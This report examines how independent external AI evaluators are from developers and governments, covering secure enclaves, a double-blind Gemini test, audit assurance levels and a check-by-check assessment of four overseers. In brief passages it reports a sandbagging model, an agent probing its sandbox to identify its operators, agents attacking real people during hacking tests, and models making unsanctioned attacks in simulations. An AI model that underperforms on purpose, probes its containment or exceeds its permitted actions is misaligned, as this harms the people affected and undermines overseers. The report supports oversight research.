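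The matrix is a good guide to where security measures are needed but weak evidence for refusing access. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and many of their examples of attacks did not involve evaluators. They do not recommend a blanket restriction. They also leave out access by government regulators, so a developer could not use the matrix to justify refusing the European AI Office, which has a legal right to demand access.

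The high rating for tampering also needs context. It covers fine-tuning, which has exposed a sandbagging model and recovered supposedly deleted biology knowledge. Tampering harms users only if the changed model reaches them. An evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the developer's servers, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. Hurel and colleagues themselves list sandboxed fine-tuning as a safeguard.

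Developers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any process on the model without copying its parameters. They recommend using technology, physical security and legal agreements together to protect this access. They preferred that evaluators work at the developer's premises, but considered this unfeasible at the time.

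The matrix also covers only the developer's secrets, with no rating for the risk that a developer reads an evaluator's unpublished questions. Bucknall and colleagues had argued a year earlier that an evaluation's independence and results can be difficult to trust if the evaluator doesn't have enough privacy. Some controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as reviewing the pattern of an evaluator's queries, would reduce that privacy further.

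### Public compute

Governments have built or funded computers that evaluators could use without asking a developer. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The United States began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time and other resources, some of which come from technology companies, including AI developers. The European Union has been setting up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers.

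Public compute works well for models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can run such a model as often as the machine's schedule allows, inspect its internals, and use its own grading software, all without showing the developer the test questions. But for a closed model, the evaluator still needs the weights. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

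An evaluator with 5,000 public chips but no access to a model's weights still has to send its questions to the developer's server, and more chips would not change this. Public compute becomes more useful for evaluating closed models if the developer can load its weights there without letting the host or the evaluator see them.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant to protect a computation from the owner of the machine, who could otherwise read the data or run a different program and return false results. At the factory, the manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

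An evaluation with PySyft, free software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, then goes roughly like this:

1. Launch. Either the developer or the evaluator rents a machine with an enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The enclave's software has no remote login through which an administrator could enter.
2. Attestation. As the software loads, the machine calculates a hash of each layer, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes. Each party supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old one. Both parties then compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If someone has changed even one line of code, the hashes will not match.
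3. Loading. If everything matches, the developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted. The report also contains a key belonging to that particular enclave, which ensures that the data can go only there.
4. Approval. Each party also brings programs, such as the developer's software for running the model and the evaluator's software for scoring answers. Either could contain an instruction to copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave, so both parties must approve the code before it runs. A party can hide some of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
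5. Release. The enclave runs the evaluation and sends the results to one or both parties, as agreed beforehand. When it shuts down, the temporary key disappears.

Attestation is most useful when the software's source code is public. A hash proves that a particular program is running, but not what that program does. If the code is public and every build of it produces an identical program, an outsider can read the code, build the program and check that its hash matches the attested one.

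An enclave could also give an evaluator deeper access. The evaluator's program could study the model's internal activity there and send out only measurements, so the weights would never leave. The developer would still have to check that the measurements did not reveal too much about the model.

### The double-blind tests of a Gemini model

In 2024 Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute tried an early version of this with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Neither side had a real secret to protect, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

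The project that Google announced on 27 August 2026 did use secret test questions. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

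Isaac and colleagues state that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. This was a real advance over the 2024 trial. However, the technical report, half of whose authors work for Google, shows that the evaluators still had to trust several companies:

| Who or what | What the evaluators had to trust |
|---|---|
| Intel and Nvidia, which made the chips | That the chips' secrets had not leaked, and that their closed low-level software was sound |
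| Google's attestation services | That they signed and checked the enclave's report honestly |
| Google's software for running Gemini | That parts nobody outside had inspected did not copy the questions |
| The enclave's operating system | That it matched its public source code, since outsiders could not build an identical copy |
| Whoever launched the enclave | That they would not switch it off |

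The biggest gap is Google's software. The project had planned to limit hidden code to approved functions, but rewriting Gemini's software to allow this would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it. AVERI had much better protection than a no-logging promise offers, but it did not have complete mathematical proof that its questions stayed secret.

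Google's double role also weakened the protection. An enclave is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, and its services helped verify the enclave. A different cloud company or a public supercomputer could host the enclave instead, and the evaluators could verify the chip's report themselves.

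The report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia, not from a measurement in the pilot. If the figure is right, a 12.5-day test would take less than 15 hours longer. The overhead may be higher for other models and machines. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of research on running language models, describes a study in which the main bottleneck was moving encrypted data between the ordinary processor and the AI chip.

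Size is a more serious obstacle. The pilot ran a fairly small, already public model on one Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone, so at least 13 such chips would have to work together as one protected system. Google and its partners have not yet tried this. According to Trask and colleagues, the main difficulty at present is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, so even a small evaluation takes a lot of preparation.

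An enclave mainly keeps the evaluator's questions private. It can also help guard against model substitution by confirming the hash of the weights it loaded. It does not stop a developer from refusing to take part, choosing an unhelpful version of the model or blocking publication.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The developer would first publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to one model. The developer could later prove that that model gave a certain answer or met a fairness standard. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or relying on a chip maker.

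*Frontier AI Auditing* reports research on zero-knowledge proofs about privacy, fairness and how well a model judges its own uncertainty, but says that they still need too much computation to be practical at scale. They also cover only statements specified in advance, so they are poorly suited to exploring unexpected behaviour. They could become a good defence against model substitution, but the developer normally needs to see the evaluator's question to produce a proof about the answer, so an evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret would still need an enclave or something similar.

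### Four levels of assurance

Technical safeguards protect individual tests, while an audit of a whole company also depends on documents, interviews and what the company chooses to mention. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage's institute would benefit from wider use of such audits, but the proposal is open about what each level cannot detect. These are its estimates from January 2026:

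| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model and a little internal information, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews, for months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
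| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and the right to examine any decision, for several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

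Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. After three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for situations with very little trust, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

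AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor cannot be sure that it has seen everything. If a company has 100,000 AI chips and its records account for 97% of their working time, the remaining 3% comes to about 2.2 million chip-hours a month. That is more than three quarters of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. The missing time may have an innocent explanation, such as poor records, but it could also hide the training of an entire model. Even with perfect records of computing, an auditor could not tell whether an employee had carried the weights out on a USB stick.

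An auditor at these levels also has to watch continuously for changes, because a company can switch off a safety filter in minutes. Auditors could work inside the company, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They could also receive data through a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction. This would let them check whether a data centre was still running the approved model without giving anyone outside a way to send commands back.

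Openness and security also conflict, as they do in arms control. The records that would prove a company's honesty may contain the secrets it most wants to protect. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this conflict, but the enclave pilot covered only one small model.

An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusions, and that confidence depends partly on the auditor's independence. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited developer must pay the auditor. The rules at AAL-1 are lighter, so an auditor could meet them and still rely on the developer for much of its income. Readers therefore need the results of the five checks as well as the level.

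### Who pays and supervises the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways to pay auditors without letting each developer choose and pay its own. Insurers or businesses that use AI in high-risk work could pay them. A regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could collect a levy from all developers. If the developers had a combined annual revenue of $50 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million, enough for about 50 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each.

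Insurers want accurate reports because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they may care mostly about losses they cover, and a catastrophe could be too large or uncertain for anyone to insure. A common fund avoids this problem, but whoever runs it gains power over the auditors. If a government both appoints the fund's managers and wants its national AI companies to grow, auditors may soften their reports to please the government instead of the developers. Assigning auditors by lot from a qualified list would help if someone independent decides who is on the list. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these payment models work and did not recommend a particular one.

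Auditors also need supervision, because an independent auditor can still be careless. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that inspects the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, to see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

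To make it harder for one government or industry to control this body, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This is a sensible safeguard against the kind of political takeover that happened to Poland's judicial council. But a body with real powers would need legislation and the agreement of several governments, so evaluators cannot count on it soon.

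AI evaluators could adopt some safeguards before any law requires them. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the result. When a company refuses to give financial auditors access to evidence without a good reason, they can count the refusal against it. AI auditors could do the same now, without asking the developer for permission.

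### Matching a safeguard to a failed check

An evaluator that fails a check should start with the cheapest safeguard that would remove or closely limit the power that caused the failure. For example, if a contract lets the developer block publication, an enclave would be expensive and would not solve the problem.

| Failed check | Cheapest safeguard | When a stronger one is needed |
|---|---|---|
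| The developer can read the evaluator's files | Keep notes and unsent questions on the evaluator's own computers, and agree on administrators and a shared log for the rest | Use an enclave if a leak would ruin the test or the questions contain dangerous information |
| The developer can choose what the evaluator sees | Name the model version in the contract, and repeat saved prompts through ordinary accounts on release day | Compare hashes of the weights through an enclave if the developer has a strong reason to substitute another model |
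| The developer can withdraw access | Agree on a fixed window, stated grounds for ending it and a notice period | Use pooled funding if the evaluator also needs the developer's fees; give a public regulator a legal right to access |
| The developer can limit what the evaluator examines | Ask for fine-tuning in a sandbox on the developer's servers, and enough queries for the planned conclusion | Move to an AAL-2 audit if the conclusion depends on the company's internal records |
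| The developer controls the tools or the results | Use the evaluator's own test software, and set a date after which it may publish | Give an outside supervisor the power to settle disputes if developers keep blocking reports |

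## A worked assessment of four AI overseers

An assessor has to find out which checks an overseer fails before choosing a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute, US government testing under Executive Order 14409, the EU AI Office and METR are useful to compare because they depend on different people. METR represents private evaluators here because it has described both its funding and what companies could keep out of its 2026 risk report. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, calls its access to developers' models voluntary but has said less about what developers can ask for in return.

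| | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No right of access; part of a government department | Taxpayers | More than 100 technical staff | Its own, amount not published |
| US testing | An executive order, voluntary for developers | Taxpayers; the civilian testing centre gets $10 million a year | Not known | Not known |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act, with powers to demand access and impose fines | The EU budget | 36 in the evaluation unit in August 2026 | Not known |
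| METR | Contracts with developers | Donations, none from AI companies, and a small EU contract | Small; three researchers carried out its inquiry at OpenAI | Developers' interfaces, partly on free tokens |

The British entries come from the AI Security Institute itself. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports another £120 million, announced in October. The American budget comes from the Associated Press, the European staff number from The Next Web, and the funding policy from METR.

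### The marks

The marks follow the capacity test, which asks what someone could do to the overseer, and record separately whether anyone has done it.

- Interference shown: someone used a power over the overseer, which lost something it had or had asked for. The motive doesn't matter, as it didn't when Manitoba's government left its courts without staff.
- Interference possible: someone has such a power, and nothing removes it or limits it closely.
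- Interference blocked: a law, a technical barrier or the overseer's own resources remove the power or limit it closely. A promise from whoever holds the power is not enough.
- Not known: the public documents do not settle the question.

If two powers fall under one check, the table shows the more serious mark and names who holds that power. The fifth check has two rows because an overseer can own its tools and still need permission to publish. The marks reflect the public record in early December 2026.

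| Check | UK institute | US testing | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can read its files? | Possible: developers | Not known | Not known | Possible: developers |
| 2. Who can choose what it sees? | Possible: developers | Possible: developers | Possible: developers | Possible: developers |
| 3. Who can withdraw access? | Shown: US government | Possible: developers | Possible: US government | Possible: developers, US government |
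| 4. Who can limit what it examines? | Possible: developers | Not known | Blocked | Possible: developers |
| 5a. Who controls its tools? | Blocked | Blocked | Not known | Blocked |
| 5b. Who controls its results? | Possible: UK government | Possible: US government | Possible: European Commission | Possible: developers |

### The British institute, check by check

An assessor starts by collecting documents. For the British institute, these include its own website, announcements by the departments that fund it and appoint its leaders, a parliamentary report, and news coverage of the 2026 access dispute. The institute's website is good evidence about its software but weaker evidence about its independence, since the institute would like people to believe it is independent.

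**Files.** The institute says that its staff have "priority access to top models", which is not the same as having copies. The technical report on Google's double-blind tests reported no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep its questions secret. The institute's questions to a closed model therefore normally reach the developer's servers, and no public document describes a barrier that stops the developer from reading them. The mark is "possible". A log that the institute could inspect might improve the mark, but a published ban on logging would not.

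The AI Security Institute's notes are safer because it has its own research platform, though even that can leak information. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, its list of posts, the institute tested in April 2026 what an AI agent could learn from inside a sandbox on the platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent runs on a developer's model, whatever it writes about such discoveries may also pass through that developer's servers.

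**What it sees.** The AI Security Institute chooses which systems to focus on, and in its first year it chose those likely to match or surpass the best existing models. But the developer supplies the version it tests. One of the institute's 2025 posts covers a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which may differ from the model released to users. The mark is "possible" until the institute can confirm that the two match, for example by comparing hashes of the weights.

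**Access.** The institute lost its early access because of the White House's request, which Stan reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss at 17 days. The mark is "shown", although an assessor could reasonably argue for "possible".

**Limits.** *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach. Without such powers, the institute has to negotiate how much access it gets. It has negotiated well, since one of its teams has tested AI companies' internal monitors by attacking them, and few outsiders get that much access. But a developer that allows this one year can refuse the next, so the mark is "possible".

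**Tools.** The institute wrote the testing framework Inspect and has since released other open-source tools, including one for following what an AI agent did and one that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. It also controls its own timetable. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in one test took action against real people. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, but no developer decided when the tests would resume. The mark is "blocked", even though the institute sometimes borrows a developer's tools, as it did when testing GPT-5.5. The pause also suggests that the institute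 meets the Canadian minimum, because it chooses its tests, sets its timetable and directs its staff.

**Results.** Neither developers nor the dispute seems to have silenced the institute. On 28 September, while the White House's request was in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. On 23 October, 12 days after news that its access was back, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack. These reports are good evidence that the institute was not silenced, but they can't show what it left out.

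The institute's own government has a clearer hold over publication. The institute is a directorate of a government department, and no statute protects it from ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the new vice-chair would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. That gives the institute influence, but it also ties one of its leaders to government policy. The government also has commercial interests in AI. The package that gave the institute £120 million put another £60 million into a fund that invests in British AI companies. If the institute finds a serious fault in one of those companies' models, ministers will have a financial reason to want the finding played down. Nothing suggests this has happened, so the mark is "possible".

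The five checks do not cover staff careers. The institute employs senior people who used to work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some may want to go back. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and their auditors. An assessor could record such rules beside the table.

### Was the loss of access interference?

An assessor could make a decent case for rating the third check "possible" instead. The institute never had a right to test anyone's models, so a developer that excludes it takes away nothing it was entitled to. Officials in Washington made a request and, as far as outsiders know, issued no legal order. The institute then regained access.

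The four legal tests deal with this argument in different ways:

- Proof of interference requires an act that affected the institute's work. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, a US official defended it to Politico, and the institute lost access. That is enough for "shown" against the US government. The evidence about Mythos 5.1, which bypassed the institute according to Jones, is weaker, because nobody has established whether Anthropic or the government made that decision.
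- Capacity to interfere does not require the assessor to settle what happened. The US government can ask again, and developers have reasons to comply, so the institute fails the test even if the September reports were exaggerated. An assessor who used only this test could stop at "possible".
- The Canadian test turns the argument around. The lack of any right to test models is the missing guarantee. Manitoba's government also breached its courts' independence simply by withdrawing the staff they needed, which supports "shown".
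- Appearance depends on what an informed observer would make of the whole episode. The observer would know that access returned after a British minister lobbied for it, and could reasonably doubt that it would survive a worse quarrel. But the observer would also have read the critical report of 28 September and would have less reason to doubt the institute's honesty.

The mark stays at "shown" because it meets even the strictest test of proof. The argument about rights does not justify the lower mark, since an overseer can lose something it had only by custom.

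The institute holds that cooperation works better. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after news of the reversal, the AI Security Institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with them to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had given an assurance that early access would continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. These are fair points about the institute's usefulness, but the minister cannot guarantee what a foreign government will ask for next year.

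An act of Parliament would improve more of the institute's marks than any other single change. If the act gave the institute a right of access backed by fines, the fourth mark would change to "blocked". The first two could change as well if the act also required developers to identify each version by its hash and to give the institute a record of who had opened its questions. The third would still depend on Washington.

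### Testing by the US government

The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified benchmarks for hacking abilities, and CAISI evaluates models more generally. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) makes testing voluntary, so a developer can decide whether to offer a model and which version. The second and third marks are therefore "possible", though in practice few developers would refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it builds.

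The first and fourth checks are marked "not known" because the answers depend on the framework's detailed terms, which CBS News found were still hidden in September. Those terms might specify whether the tests run on the government's computers or the developer's, and whether testers can fine-tune the model. Anyone who assumes a security agency must have arranged good terms is relying on its reputation.

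The rating for tools is "blocked" because the NSA controls the benchmarks. Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Liu's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists article to bring in federally funded research centres would help with this. Agencies with security clearance would keep the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services. Liu concedes that this would take time and money but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff.

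Results are marked "possible" because the government itself might influence them. The Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that a White House office wanted informal reports from its staff. Nobody has shown that the office changed or suppressed a finding, so the mark isn't "shown".

The administration's defence is that testing protects the country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists aims that include stronger cybersecurity and safer critical infrastructure, but also keeping the United States the global leader in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Officials who hold both views have good reason to look for dangerous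 flaws, but less reason to publicly disclose a flaw in an American model that is competing with a Chinese one.

Publishing the framework's terms would change the most marks. It could resolve both "not known" entries without revealing any test questions, and it would cost almost nothing.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the only "blocked" mark in the fourth row. Articles 92 and 101 of the AI Act back its demands for access with fines, and a refusal is easy to see.

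A substituted model is much harder to detect. The act also punishes misleading information, but the AI Office first has to notice that the model it received differs from the one on sale. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. The AI Office therefore gets only "possible" on the second check. On the third check, Article 101 protects the AI Office fairly well against developers, but not against a US government that forbids developers to cooperate.

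How early the AI Office can step in is disputed. Stan wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the act's exclusion of models still in development suggests a later start. The difference does not change any of the marks, but it could determine whether a model is evaluated before or after the public starts using it.

Files and tools are marked "not known" because no public document describes how the AI Office would conduct an evaluation under Article 92. The developer could read the AI Office's questions if they were sent through its interface, but not if the AI Office ran the model in a secure enclave. Results are marked "possible" because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants a strong European AI industry. A developer cannot veto the Commission's decisions, although it can challenge them in court.

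Critics point to the evaluation unit's small staff of 36. The AI Office can partly address this by appointing outside experts. Stan also notes that the office's powers cover every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, so they apply to American developers too. But the powers help only if someone has time to use them. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, all 36 staff, doing nothing else, could complete 24 a year.

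More staff would not change any marks, because a staff shortage is not interference by a developer. A published procedure would change two marks if it explained where tests run, who can read the questions and whose software the AI Office uses.

### METR

METR is rated "possible" in five of the six rows, and developers hold a power in all five. METR tests closed models through the developers' interfaces, so developers can read its questions, and they also supply the version it tests. The terms of such work are rarely public. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include METR staff, acknowledges that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

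The fourth mark is close to "shown" because METR's researchers could not query the main model involved during their inquiry at OpenAI. The mark would change if OpenAI had refused a request to query it, but METR may never have asked. OpenAI may also have had a good reason to keep that model switched off.

On the third check, the US government shares the power with developers. METR would be as exposed as anyone else to another order like the June directive on Fable 5.

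METR earns "blocked" for tools because it designs its own tasks, runs them in Inspect and can overrule a misleading first score, as it did with GPT-5.4. Its mark for results follows from its announcement of the May 2026 risk report, which states that companies had to approve the release of their non-public evidence.

METR has answered its critics by saying that it accepts no money from AI companies and that they had no editorial control over that report. Both points matter a lot, because a developer that dislikes a finding cannot cut METR's salaries or rewrite its conclusions. But the developer can still decline to share its next model, and METR's independent funding and editorial control do not prevent that.

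Standard contract terms would help METR most. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them mainly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, but they could also cover notice periods, the depth of access, the model version and a deadline for reviewing reports. If all the leading developers signed them and an outsider could enforce them, up to four of METR's marks might become "blocked". The third mark would stay "possible", because a government order can override a contract.

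### Why the marks do not make a score

If the marks are converted into points, the ranking depends on how "not known" is scored. Suppose "blocked" is worth two points, "possible" one, and "shown" and "not known" none. METR then comes first with seven points, followed by the British institute with six and the American and European bodies with five each. If "not known" is worth one point instead, METR and the American and European bodies tie on seven, and the British institute comes last.

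Both rankings are misleading. The American and European bodies get the same total, although the European body can enforce its access with fines and the American one has classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework. The British institute loses a point because its dispute became public, while a body that lost access quietly would keep the point. METR ranks at or near the top even though a developer can legally refuse it access.

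Who holds the powers is more informative than how many there are. Developers hold most of the powers listed for METR, while governments or the Commission hold every power over results at the three public bodies. Remedies for one kind of dependence may do little about the other. For example, public funding means the British institute doesn't have to rely on developers' money, but it leaves the institute dependent on ministers.

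Another British organisation has the opposite problem. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new independent nonprofit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. As much as two thirds of its backing could come from developers, mainly as compute, model credits and access. This is a sensible way to get expensive technology, because the lab's job is to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments, not to judge AI models. But if it found that a sponsor's model helped people design pathogens, it would be reporting on a company that supplied much of its equipment. The government announced the lab on the same day as the institute's extra £120 million, which came entirely from taxpayers.

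Testers' dependence on a government can matter even when no developer has obvious leverage over them. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. There is no sign that the finding is wrong, but it was welcome in Washington, so a sceptical reader in Beijing would want to see the test records.

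The overseers also depend on one another. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. A fault in Inspect could distort the results of several overseers at once, much as one fault in the English courts' software affected many tribunals. Because Inspect's code is public, any of these overseers could find the fault without waiting for the British institute to admit it.

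Which overseer is most independent therefore depends on whose influence concerns the reader. Against a developer that refuses to cooperate, the AI Office has the strongest legal position, but the British institute has a better record of finding things out. METR is the freest of the four from ministers and officials but the most exposed to developers. The American body is the least likely to lose access, because developers have much to fear from offending the US government, but outsiders can check less of its work than of the other three's.

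If every American developer denied the British institute access, it could still test models with public weights on its own computers. The institute has found that recent models of this kind match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could still study dangerous abilities, but some would already have been in public use for half a year.
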